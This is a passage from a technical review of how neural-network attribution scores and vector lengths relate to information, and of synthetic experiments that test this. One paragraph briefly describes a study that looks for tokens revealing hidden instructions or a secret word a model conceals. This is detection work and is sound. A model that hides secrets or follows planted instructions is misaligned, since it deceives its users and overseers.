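If the vectors are at right angles, the last term is zero, so the squared length is ka² and the length is a√k. This happens when the target consists of several independent bits and each clue concerns a different one. The information gain and the squared length then grow in proportion to the number of clues, but the length only doubles when the number of clues quadruples. A plot of length against the number of clues would therefore flatten even though each clue adds the same amount of information.

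If the vectors all point in the same direction, the length is ka and the squared length is k²a². This happens when the clues all favour the same answer to the same question. With 70% clues to a balanced yes-or-no question, the length of ũ is half the log-odds, which gives the following figures:

| Clues, all agreeing | Length | Information gain by the formula (bits) | Actual information gain (bits) |
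|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.17 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 2.12 | 3.24 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 4.24 | 12.9 | 1.00 |

The actual gains are higher than the average information in the same number of clues, because here the clues happen to agree. The formula is close for one clue and 37% too high for two. With three clues it gives more than 1 bit, which is impossible for this question.

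The formula has to fail for strong evidence whenever the number of possible outcomes is finite and each has a positive probability. The information gain can then never exceed −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the least likely outcome. In text8, where the rarest words occur once in 17 million, that limit is about 16.6 nats. A vector's length has no limit. (The entropy of the target is a stricter limit, but it applies to the average information gain, not to the gain from a single word.)

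The length of a vector depends on the angles between the contributions to it, so either length or information can rise steadily while the other levels off.

### Short vectors with large attention weights

The norm-based attention analysis of Kobayashi and colleagues scores a word by the length ‖αf(x)‖, where α is the word's attention weight and f(x) is its vector after a linear transformation. An attention head, a unit that combines word vectors, outputs the sum of αf(x) over all the words. This decomposition is exact, but it does not establish that a longer vector carries more information about a target.

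In BERT, the length of f(x) typically varied by 22% around its average across 992 passages from Wikipedia. The attention weight and this length had a rank correlation of −0.69 for the marker that separates passages, which has large weights and short vectors, but only −0.06 for ordinary words.

Kobayashi and colleagues also found that rarer words had longer vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of f(x) was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was 0.06. This fits Oyama and colleagues' theory, since rare words tend to have a higher information gain, but frequency is only a rough proxy for information.

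In a second test, Kobayashi and colleagues used a German-to-English translation model and checked whether the German word with the highest score was the correct match for a given English word. In the best layer, the error rate was 25.0% with norm-based scores and 29.8% with attention weights.

They also tried to find the best layer by choosing the one with the longest vectors. This worked when they matched German words to the English word the model had just read, again with an error rate of 25.0%. When they matched German words to the English word the model was about to output, the chosen layer had an error rate of 83.0%, although another layer achieved 41.4%.

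These scores also behave differently from word embeddings as evidence accumulates, because the attention weights in a head add up to 1. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the triangle inequality to show that a head's output can't be longer than the weighted average length of its value vectors, which the attention weights multiply. If *k* words have equal weights and value vectors of length *a*, each word's score is *a*/*k*. The output has length *a* if the vectors point in the same direction, and *a*/√*k* if they are at right angles to each other. Adding informative words can therefore lower every word's score and even shorten the output.

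*One Token Is Enough* concludes from the bound that a head can keep its effect close to zero by giving most of its attention to a word with a short vector. Many language models seem to use the first token of the text this way, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured value vectors in five open-weight models and found that sinks' vectors were typically 3 to 10 times shorter than those of other tokens. The vectors of other tokens were roughly at right angles to each other or pointed in somewhat similar directions.

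A short vector can still matter. In *Contribution Weights* (2026), the vectors of sinks point against those of the other tokens. When the researchers shortened the first token's vector in layers 2 to 30 of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the model became steadily worse at predicting text, which suggests that the sink affects the model's predictions.

A norm-based score ignores direction, so it gives the same value to a vector that adds to the output and to one of equal length that cancels part of it. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1, and the other tokens together have a weight of 0.1 and vectors of length 1 that all point the same way. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the other tokens contribute one of length 0.10. If these point in opposite directions, the output has a length of 0.01, and without the sink it would be ten times longer.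 Real sinks oppose the other tokens less strongly than this.

### Word lengths as attribution scores

*NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) computes a word's attribution score by multiplying two numbers. The first is the length of the word's embedding at the model's input. The second, called LogAt, is the raw score that the model's final classification layer gives the predicted class when applied to that word's last activation, as if the word alone represented the whole text.

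NormXLogit cites Oyama and colleagues' result as a reason to use the length of raw input embeddings. However, the theorem concerns embeddings trained to predict neighbouring words, or the final activations of a language model. Raw input embeddings are neither, so support for using their length has to come from experiments.

Abbasi and colleagues removed or masked the words with the highest scores and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger drop means that the method found words the model relied on. The table gives the average drop for sentiment in film reviews (SST-2) and for whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI):

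| Scores | SST-2, Llama 2 | SST-2, BERT | MNLI, Llama 2 | MNLI, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.256 | 0.245 | 0.421 | 0.361 |
| Embedding length alone | 0.299 | 0.311 | 0.420 | 0.393 |
| LogAt alone | 0.341 | 0.364 | 0.518 | 0.566 |
| NormXLogit | 0.341 | 0.423 | 0.519 | 0.556 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.220 | 0.367 | 0.448 | 0.466 |

They tested three models on three classification tasks. Length alone beat a random order in seven of the nine cases, by 0.035 on average across all nine. LogAt alone beat a random order in all nine, by an average of 0.118. Multiplying LogAt by the length improved the result in six cases, made no difference in one and worsened it in two, with an average gain of 0.012. Most of NormXLogit's success in classification therefore comes from LogAt.

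Embedding length did best on the task of rating how similar two sentences are. For DeBERTa, it beat every other method Abbasi and colleagues tried, including Integrated Gradients and NormXLogit. They explain that the two sentences often begin alike, so the words that distinguish them usually come near the end. Those words happened to be rarer, and rarer words tend to have longer embeddings.

An input embedding's length also doesn't depend on the rest of the input. In "Oh, that's just great", the embedding of "great" has the same length whether or not an earlier sentence makes the sarcasm obvious. If an experimenter adds context or repeats a clue, this part of the NormXLogit score stays the same, so any change in the score must come from LogAt.

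### Attention scores and mutual information

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, compared attention scores directly with mutual information. They used small networks with a single attention layer and 11 data sets, including film reviews, medical records and simple questions. For each text, they ranked the activations entering the attention layer by their attention scores. They then grouped activations of the same rank across all texts and estimated each group's mutual information with the model's output.

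The rank correlation between attention score and mutual information averaged 0.80 for additive attention, which computes the scores with a small neural network. It was 0.74 for a deeper version of that network and only 0.45 for dot-product attention, the kind closest to what today's language models use. The scores were least reliable when they were close together, and making them more uneven improved the correlation or left it unchanged in 85 of 99 tests.

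These correlations compare only rankings, so they don't show whether scores grow in proportion to information. Some of the agreement may also result from the method, because the mutual information is measured with the model's own output, and an activation with a large attention weight has more influence on that output.

### Gradient lengths and changes in log-probability

In *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, Oh and Schuler (2023) measured how much each earlier word contributes to predicting the next one. They split a language model's final scores exactly into one part per earlier word, plus a remainder from the network's constant terms. They define an earlier word's importance as the drop, in bits, in the next word's log-probability when they subtract the earlier word's part.

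In OPT, a language model with 125 million parameters, attention weights and gradient lengths both correlated only weakly with the change in log-probability across more than 180 million pairs of words. The correlation was somewhat stronger for gradient lengths.

Gradient saturation is one reason. If the model gives the next word a probability *p*, the gradient of log *p* with respect to that word's raw score is 1 − *p*. All the gradients therefore shrink together when the prediction is confident, however much the earlier words contributed to it. Oh and Schuler warn that this could be a particular problem for large models, which are often confident.

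The change in log-probability was more closely related to information. For each predicted word, Oh and Schuler took the earlier word with the largest contribution and looked for properties that explained the contribution's size. The strongest was pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. For example, "wedding" contributes a lot to predicting "groom". Pointwise mutual information explained more than whether the words were grammatically connected or referred to the same thing. This is also a correlation, and it covers only the most important earlier word for each prediction.

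### Choosing informative positions in 2026 models

A more recent comparison tests whether activation length can find the informative parts of a text. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied a tool that translates a language model's activations into short written explanations. Explaining every token takes a lot of compute, so they looked for a signal that is easy to compute and picks out the tokens worth explaining.

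The researchers generated 4.7 million explanations with four models and four data sets. The texts contained a threat, such as a hidden instruction or a secret word that the model was concealing. Another language model judged whether each explanation was about the threat. The researchers then computed the AUC of each of 13 signals for separating relevant tokens from the rest. These signals included the length of the activation relative to the median, and surprisal, which is −log of the probability that the model gave to the token.

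Surprisal was a weak signal, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.63 in all 14 combinations of model and data set. Vector length was further from chance on average, but not always in the same direction. On one data set of hidden instructions, its AUC was about 0.61 for two Gemma models but about 0.35 for Qwen and Llama, so relevant tokens tended to have longer vectors in the Gemma models and shorter ones in the others. For Qwen and Llama, ranking tokens by vector length, longest first, would have been worse than ranking them at random.

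Torrielli and colleagues note that a few fixed components, which hardly depend on the input, account for most of an activation's length. This may help explain why length was unreliable. In 12 of the 14 combinations, a simple model given only a token's place in the conversation, such as whether it belonged to the user's message or the reply, did better than the best of the 13 signals.

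## Experiments that vary how informative a feature is

Ordinary text makes it hard to test whether long vectors mark informative words, because nobody knows exactly how much information each word carries about the target. An experimenter who generates the data can set that amount, raise it in steps, and plot the attribution score at each step to get a response curve. Few studies plot this curve, and most vary the information only to check whether a method finds or ranks the right features.

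### What a sound test needs

The experimenter has to know how much information the feature carries at each level, which usually means generating the data from a known formula. Two levels can show only whether the score goes up, so the experimenter needs several more to distinguish a straight line from a curve that flattens.

The model also has to use the signal, or a flat curve may result from a poor model and not from the attribution method. One way to check is to compare the model's loss with the lowest possible loss. The experimenter should record the raw scores as well as the shares. Several models should be trained at each level of informativeness, because two networks trained on the same data can give different scores.

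Experimenters can also either retrain the model at each level of informativeness or change the input of one fixed model. Suppose a clue to a yes-or-no question improves from being right 70% of the time to 90%. A fixed model that learned from the old clue still adds 0.847 to the log-odds whenever the clue is "yes", so the clue's score for a given case doesn't change. A retrained model adds 2.197. Weight norms can't change in a fixed model. They can change with retraining, but so can other things, such as the scale of the outputs.

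Retrained models can pick up traces of the experimenter's own changes too. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse tests that delete an image's most important pixels and train a new classifier on what is left. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. Deleting the object leaves a hole on the same side, and the new classifier can read the answer from the hole. If *x*′ is the image after the deletion, *C* the class and *M* the shape of the deleted area, then

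I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the hole. The third offsets the second, but it is zero if the hole is plainly visible, for instance when every deleted pixel has the same reserved colour. Rong and colleagues therefore fill the holes with noisy estimates that are hard to tell from real pixels. An experiment that removes a signal to make a feature less informative needs similar care to hide the removal.

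### Accuracy only bounds the information

It is tempting to measure a feature's information by the accuracy of a model that uses nothing else. Rong and colleagues explain why this gives only a range. For two equally common classes, the best possible accuracy satisfies

(1 + I)/2 ≤ accuracy ≤ H₂⁻¹(1 − I),

where *I* is the mutual information in bits. H₂(a) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose likelier answer has probability *a*, and H₂⁻¹ turns an entropy back into that probability.

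The range exists because accuracy and information are averages of different quantities. If the best classifier has a chance *a* of being right about an input, that input contributes *a* to the accuracy and 1 − H₂(a) to the information. The second quantity rises more steeply as *a* approaches 1. A feature that is decisive in some cases and useless in others therefore carries more information than one that is moderately helpful every time, when both give the same accuracy.

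Two clues can allow the same accuracy but carry different amounts of information. A clue that is always present and right 75% of the time carries 0.19 bits. A clue that determines the answer in half of all cases and is absent from the rest also allows 75% accuracy, but it carries 0.50 bits. The clue that allows higher accuracy can even carry less information. A clue that is always present and right 72% of the time carries 0.14 bits, while a clue that determines the answer but appears in only 30% of cases carries 0.30 bits and allows only 65% accuracy.

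### SynthGene: three levels in one model

Varshneya and colleagues built a synthetic data set, SynthGene, to test InTense, their method of scoring modalities by weight norms. It has 10,000 examples, half of them positive. Each example has ten modalities, and each modality is a sequence of 100 letters drawn at random from A, C, G and T.

The experimenters insert a seven-letter string at a random position in modality *m* with probability *p*ₘ, using one string for positive examples and another for negative examples. The probability is 0.2 for modality 2, 0.3 for modality 4, 0.5 for modality 7, and zero for the other seven modalities.

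Each string belongs to one class, so it determines the label whenever it appears. Otherwise, the modality gives no information about the label. The modality's mutual information with the label is therefore *p*ₘ bits, and the best accuracy from that modality alone is (1 + *p*ₘ)/2. Either string also appears by chance in about 0.6% of sequences, which hardly changes these figures. Together, the three modalities carry 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.72 bits, less than the 1 bit obtained by adding their separate values, because two strings in the same example are redundant.

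Varshneya and colleagues trained InTense on all ten modalities and trained a separate model on each one. The InTense scores of the three informative modalities rose with *p*ₘ and correlated with the accuracies of the separate models. The other seven modalities got very low scores, and their separate models were right about half the time. Varshneya and colleagues present the scores in a chart and draw conclusions only about the order of the scores and this correlation.

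Several quite different response curves would produce the same order. The table shows the values the set-up implies for SAGE (the Shapley method that measures bits) and for InTense under two assumptions about training. These figures are not results from the paper.

| | Modality 2 | Modality 4 | Modality 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information alone (bits) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Best accuracy alone | 60% | 65% | 75% |
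| SAGE score of an ideal model (bits) | 0.130 | 0.205 | 0.385 |
| InTense score, negligible penalty | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| InTense score, strong penalty | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The fourth row assumes that each subnetwork outputs +1 for the positive string, −1 for the negative one and 0 for neither. The average squared output is then *p*, so InTense's normalisation divides the output by √*p*. If a string changes the log-odds by the same amount *c* in every modality, the weight must be *c*√*p*. The norm then grows with the square root of the information, so four times as many bits only double the norm.

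The last row shows the results of adding 0.05 times the squared sum of the norms to the average loss. This penalty shrinks the weights on rarer strings the most, because a large weight on a rare string improves few predictions. With it, the scores rise much faster than the information. Modality 7 has 2.5 times the information of modality 2 but more than ten times the score.

SynthGene can't show whether InTense scores rise in proportion to information, flatten or accelerate, because it has only three non-zero levels of information, and they belong to different modalities of the same model. The scores are also shares, and Varshneya and colleagues report no repeated runs for them. The theorem behind InTense doesn't settle the question either. A better test would raise *p* in a single modality from 0 to 1 in ten steps, train several networks at each step, and record the norms before converting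 them to shares.

A second data set, SynthGene-Tri, tests interactions between modalities. It has three modalities, and the label is 1 when exactly one of the first two contains a certain string (an exclusive-or, or XOR) and 0 otherwise. The third modality is irrelevant to the label. If each of the first two contains the string half the time, only their combination is informative.

InTense gave a high score only to the interaction between the first two modalities, which is correct. An earlier method, MultiRoute, gave its highest scores to the interaction of all three, and so did InTense without its full normalisation. This shows that the full normalisation makes InTense score the correct interaction highest, but the experiment used only one level of information, so it doesn't test whether scores grow with information.

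### Weak, medium and strong effects

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, varied the strength of features in a regression. Their target is a sum of separate effects plus noise with variance 1:

Y = β₀ + β₁g(X₁) + … + β₁₂g(X₁₂) + ε.

Each feature's true effect is β*g*(x). The coefficient β is 0.1 for four of the 12 features, 0.4 for another four and 1 for the remaining four. The function *g* is linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous, and further versions use binary features or features with four categories. Koenen and Wright trained 200 networks and applied more than a dozen attribution methods to 1,000 test cases. For each feature, they computed the correlation between its scores and its true effects across those cases.

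Fast approximations of Shapley values and methods that compare the input with a baseline, such as Integrated Gradients, recovered the effects well for every type of feature. The correlations were higher for stronger effects. The Shapley approximations tended to do better than the other methods on weak and medium effects.

Gradient × input did well on linear and nearly linear effects. It did only moderately well on other effects and had trouble even with strong ones. For weak binary features, its correlations were negative. Plain gradients did worst, with correlations scattered around zero for continuous features and strongly negative for binary ones.

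These correlations don't measure the size of the scores. If a method multiplied all the scores of the weak features by ten, every correlation would stay the same. The correlations rise with β because a network learns strong effects more accurately, so they could rise even if the scores didn't grow.

For linear effects, we can easily calculate how large a perfect method's scores would be. The table assumes that each feature has variance 1. The local score is β times the feature's distance from its average, which is the score Integrated Gradients would give with the average as the baseline.

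| β | Average size of the local score | Variance explained | Bits added once the others are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.107 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.500 |

From the weakest features to the strongest, the local scores grow tenfold, the variance explained grows a hundredfold, and the information grows about seventyfold. A global score such as SAGE with squared error would grow in proportion to the variance explained. These scores would all be correct without being proportional to the information.

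In the linear case, the networks explained 81% of the target's variance, close to the best possible model's 82% or so. They did less well on the other continuous effects, where they explained 60%.

How well plain gradients perform depends on the measure. In a linear model, a feature's gradient is β in every test case. Because it doesn't vary between cases, it fails the correlation test, but its size equals the strength of the effect. In another experiment, Koenen and Wright used 20 features, half of them irrelevant, and checked which ones ranked in the top ten. Plain gradients separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly when the effects were linear or the features were categorical.

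Other benchmarks rescale the scores before measuring anything. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared five methods on synthetic tables with 20 features and made each method's scores add up to 1 for every case. In a task based on products of features, 14 of the 20 features were pure noise. SHAP gave these features 50% of the total, Integrated Gradients gave them 53%, and Katakam's own method, which filters the gradients, gave them 40%.

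Some of this may be due to the network rather than the attribution methods. Katakam's network fitted its training data perfectly, including randomly corrupted labels, so it may actually have used the noise features. The study also measures rank correlation and how many of the most important features each method finds, but it doesn't vary signal strength in steps.

### A dog in one to ten kinds of scene

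*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) comes closest to measuring a response curve. Its data set, BAM, consists of photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields, with objects pasted in. Yang and Kim trained ten classifiers to recognise the scene. For the first, they pasted a dog into every picture of a bamboo forest. For the second, they pasted dogs into two kinds of scene, including the bamboo forest, and so on up to all ten.

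Yang and Kim expect the dog to matter less as it becomes more common. Whether its information also falls depends on how one measures it. If the other scenes contain no dogs, the average information that a dog's presence or absence gives about the scene is highest when half of the scenes have one. But for explaining a picture of a bamboo forest with a dog in it, the relevant measure is how strongly the dog indicates that scene. This is the logarithm of the factor by which the dog raises the probability of "bamboo forest", and it falls steadily as dogs appear in more scenes.

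The table adds both quantities to some of Yang and Kim's accuracy results for bamboo forests.

| Kinds of scene with a dog | Average information about the scene (bits) | Evidence for "bamboo forest" from a dog (bits) | Accuracy with the dog | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 3.32 | 97% | 78% |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.74 | 96% | 81% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 96% | 78% |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 95% | 81% |
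| 7 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 92% | 93% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 93% |

The classifiers' reliance on the dog matches neither quantity. Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when it appeared in up to six kinds of scene, and by almost nothing when it appeared in seven or more, even though the evidence it provided shrank gradually. One possible reason is that the dog was redundant, since the last four classifiers recognised 93% of bamboo forests without one.

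A faithful attribution score should therefore drop suddenly too, whereas a score that tracked the evidence would decline smoothly. Grad-CAM and TCAV scores followed the fall in reliance closely. Grad-CAM takes gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, and TCAV measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept such as "dog". The scores of the other methods changed much less, and those of guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, hardly changed at all.

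Yang and Kim rescaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the values inside the dog's outline. They then compared each classifier with the one trained on dogs everywhere. Because of the rescaling, the average is relative to the brightest pixels in the same heatmap, so it could change because those pixels changed. They describe one classifier per level, so it is hard to tell whether a small bump in a curve is real.

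### Longer and stronger patterns in time series

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) inserted a pattern at a random place in a noisy series of 150 time steps. The pattern was a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a gradual trend. In four data sets, its amplitude was 1 in the first class and 2 in the second. In the other four, it lasted 30 steps in the first class and 60 in the second.

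They trained two kinds of network, InceptionTime and a ResNet, to tell the classes apart, and applied plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a method that hides parts of the input. Their first measure was how well the highest scores matched the pattern's true location, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The match was better for the longer or stronger pattern in seven of the eight data sets. For the sine waves of different amplitude, Integrated Gradients scored 0.26 on the weaker waves and 0.65 on the stronger ones in InceptionTime, and 0.17 and 0.26 in the ResNet.

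Their second measure was how much the prediction worsened when they replaced the highest-scoring time steps, compared with the lowest-scoring ones. By this measure, the scores were better for the shorter or weaker pattern in six of the eight data sets. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

Neither measure depends on the absolute size of the scores, because both use only the order of the time steps. The study also has just two levels, and the difference between them is what the network has to detect. A stronger wave is easier to distinguish from the noise, but it isn't necessarily more informative about the class. A network can learn to detect the strong wave and recognise the other class by its absence. To vary information, Baer and colleagues would have had to change how reliably the pattern indicates the class, as SynthGene does.

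### Tabular foundation models and three meanings of importance

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026), the most recent and most careful of these simulation studies, tests whether importance scores match known values in the population the data come from. A tabular foundation model is a pretrained network that takes a table of labelled rows and predicts the labels of new rows without changing its weights. The study compares two such models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three methods that combine many decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and with the elastic net, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

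Yasenov and Adams-Cohen generated tables with 200 or 1,000 training rows and 10 or 50 features. In each table, 60% of the features are irrelevant. Some of the others are signals that affect the target directly. A *proxy* is correlated with a signal but has no effect of its own. A *redundant pair* is two correlated features that affect the target only through their average.

The correlation within these pairs is 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The target depends on the signals in one of four ways: linearly, with a threshold, through a mixture of curves, or only through products of two signals. This gives 48 settings, each with 50 generated data sets.

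The study varies the correlation, which changes how informative a proxy or a member of a redundant pair is about the target. It keeps the strength of the signal fixed, with every coefficient at 1 and the signal variance at four times the noise variance, so it can't show how scores change as an effect gets stronger.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen define importance as an improvement in squared error, and they calculate the true value exactly for three versions of it. *Marginal* importance is what a feature contributes alone. *Conditional* importance is what it adds once all the others are known. *Shapley* importance is the usual average over all orders. (A fourth version records only whether the target depends on the feature at all.) For a linear target, their formulas give the following values:

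| Correlation | Proxy: marginal | Proxy: Shapley | Proxy: conditional | Pair member: marginal | Pair member: Shapley | Pair member: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.375 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.475 | 0.05 |

The three importance measures respond differently to the same change in the data. As the correlation between a pair of features rises to 0.9, the marginal importance of a feature in the pair more than triples, its Shapley importance nearly doubles, and its conditional importance falls by about four-fifths. As a proxy improves, its marginal and Shapley importance rise, but its conditional importance stays at zero.

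Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example in which features interact. The target is the product of two independent features, *Z* and *W*, plus noise, and a third feature, *Q*, is a proxy for *Z*. None of the three has any marginal importance, and *Q* has no conditional importance either. But *Q* has positive Shapley importance, because it helps predict the target when *W* is known and *Z* isn't.

If *Q* has a correlation of ρ with *Z*, the Shapley values are ρ²/6 for *Q*, ½ + ρ²/6 for *W* and ½ − ρ²/3 for *Z*. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the score of *W* from 0.54 to 0.64, although *W* itself is unchanged. Making one feature more informative can therefore raise or lower another feature's score.

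To estimate the three kinds of importance, the researchers trained a model on one feature at a time, left out one feature at a time, and applied SAGE with conditional sampling. They used SAGE only on tables with ten features because it takes so much compute. They then checked whether the highest scores belonged to the right features, whether the relevant features were in the right order, and how far each feature's share of the total was from its true share.

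On the mixture of curves, as is typical, the foundation models' advantage is clearest for marginal importance. The table gives averages over all correlations and table sizes, with a range for the three tree methods.

| Importance and measure | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Tree methods | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal: rank correlation | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81–0.87 | −0.03 |
| Marginal: error in shares | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.053–0.098 | 0.139 |
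| Conditional: rank correlation | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.21 |
| Conditional: error in shares | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.027–0.031 | 0.163 |
| Shapley: rank correlation | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79–0.82 | −0.04 |
| Shapley: error in shares | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.057–0.061 | 0.207 |

The Shapley errors look larger partly because those tables have only ten features, so each share is bigger. Rank correlations also understate how good the estimates are, because the members of a redundant pair have exactly equal importance and an estimate that puts one slightly ahead of the other lowers the correlation.

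The elastic net serves as a control. When the target was linear, its scores were about as accurate as the foundation models' scores, or more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for conditional importance. When the target was a mixture of curves, the same scoring procedure gave nearly useless rankings. The features were still informative, but a linear model can't use most of that information.

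The other models also missed part of the signal, which makes up 80% of the target's variance in this study, when the target depended only on products. TabPFN-3 missed about a quarter of the signal, CatBoost half, XGBoost more than two-thirds, and the elastic net all of it. Each model's SAGE scores describe only the part of the signal that the model captured.

In the same setting, every feature's true marginal importance is zero. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen added up the absolute values of the estimated scores and divided by the target's variance. The result was 0.07 for TabPFN-3, 0.32 for TabICLv2, and between 1.7 and 6.5 for the tree methods. For the tree methods, the absolute scores of features with no information of their own thus added up to more than the target's variance.

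Overfitting probably explains much of this. The researchers trained the tree methods on single features using settings chosen for the full table. A model that fits noise predicts worse than a constant, so its score is negative. The researchers warn that separate tuning might shrink the foundation models' advantage.

The researchers report few separate figures for each correlation. With 200 rows, 50 features and a correlation of 0.5, the rank correlation for marginal importance was about 0.21 higher for TabPFN-3 than for the average tree method, and 0.18 higher for TabICLv2. The tree methods did better in one of the hardest settings, where the target depended on products, the tables had 1,000 rows and 50 features, and the correlation was 0.9. They averaged 0.75 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well the highest conditional scores picked out the right features, compared with 0.67 for TabPFN-3 and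 0.57 for TabICLv2.

Conditional importance is hard to estimate when features are highly correlated because it is so small. In the linear case, a feature in a redundant pair has a conditional importance of only 0.05 at a correlation of 0.9, so a small error in either of the two models being compared can hide it.

The study measures selection, rank and share, and it measures the total only for the product setting. If a model found only half of the signal, but in the right proportions, its shares would have no error even though all its raw scores would be half as large as they should be.

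The same simulations could still produce a response curve. For a linear target, the proxy's true marginal importance is 0, 0.25 and 0.81 at the three correlations, and there are 50 data sets at each correlation for every table size. Plotting the proxy's raw score against those values would show whether the score rises in proportion to them, at least over three points. Simulating more correlations would add points to the curve. Foundation models would suit this test because their weights stay fixed while the labelled rows change, so differences between training runs couldn't distort the result.

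## Experiments that add more evidence, new or repeated

An experimenter can also add features to the input instead of strengthening one. With an ideal model, SAGE gives each of *k* exact copies of a feature 1/*k* of the total, while leave-one-out methods give every copy zero. But trained networks aren't ideal, and many popular methods work differently from both, so it takes experiments to find out how adding features changes the scores and their sum.

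### Two patches, either of which is enough

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, made images for this purpose. They kept the weights of a trained image classifier fixed and used an optimiser to draw two patches on random noise. The optimiser adjusted the patches until either one alone produced the same output for a chosen class as both together. Because the patches are defined by the network's output, we know that the model responds to them.

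Khakzar and colleagues think the two patches should get equal scores, since they contribute equally. They added up the scores inside each patch and computed the correlation between the two sums. The correlation is positive if the sums tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which one of the two patches had no effect on the output.

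| Method | Correlation between two sufficient patches | Credit for an irrelevant patch (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Plain gradient | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| FullGrad | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| Information bottleneck | −0.22 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.57 | 0.45 |
| Extremal Perturbation | −0.68 | 0.05 |

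Extremal Perturbation usually credits just one patch because it searches for the smallest region that preserves the output when everything else is removed. One patch is enough to preserve the output, and including the other would only enlarge the region. The information-bottleneck method of Schulz and colleagues also keeps as little of the image as it can, and it too tends to favour one patch.

Guided backpropagation looks best in the first column, but it also gives a lot of credit to a patch that has no effect. Khakzar and colleagues warn that such a method may credit both relevant patches simply because it credits everything in the image. Grad-CAM is the most convincing of the methods that credit both, since it gives the irrelevant patch little credit.

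The correlation is a flawed measure of equal division, though. If a method splits a total of 10 into 5.1 and 4.9 for one image and into 4.9 and 5.1 for the next, the correlation is −1, although the division is almost equal. If the scores are 9 and 1 for one image and 18 and 2 for the next, the correlation is +1, although the division is very unequal. The test also compares methods only on images that contain both patches, so it doesn't measure whether the total changes when the second patch is added.

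### Redundant columns in a table

In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020), Barr, Xu and colleagues compared scores before and after adding redundant features. They generated two features and used a formula to assign each row to one of two classes. A small neural network learned to separate the classes perfectly. They then added two columns of random mixtures of the original features and two of pure noise, and trained a network with six inputs on the same labels.

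The SHAP scores changed considerably. The scores for the informative, redundant and noise columns did not add up to the original scores. Barr and colleagues show this discrepancy in contour maps but do not give a number for its size.

This is consistent with completeness, which fixes only the sum of all the scores within one model. If a new column is x₁ + x₂ and gets a score of 0.3, we can't tell from that score how much belongs to x₁ and how much to x₂. The new network may also give a different output for the same row, which would change the total.

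In another test, Barr and colleagues kept only the two original features and gave them a correlation of 0.5. The SHAP scores appeared to shrink, but when they recomputed the scores using the uncorrelated data as the reference, the scores looked much as they had before. The model's average prediction was higher on the correlated data, and SHAP measures contributions from that average. So when features become redundant, their scores can fall just because the baseline has moved.

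### Repeating an instruction

Language models often get the same information several times, for instance when a prompt restates an instruction or a search returns overlapping passages. For such inputs, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score called RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation). They divide the prompt into units, such as an instruction, a question or a passage, and score each unit *Cᵢ* by

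RISE(Cᵢ) = I(Cᵢ; T | all other units) / Σⱼ I(Cⱼ; T | all other units),

where *T* is the model's prediction of the next word. The numerator is the information that a unit adds once the model has all the others, and the denominator turns it into a share.

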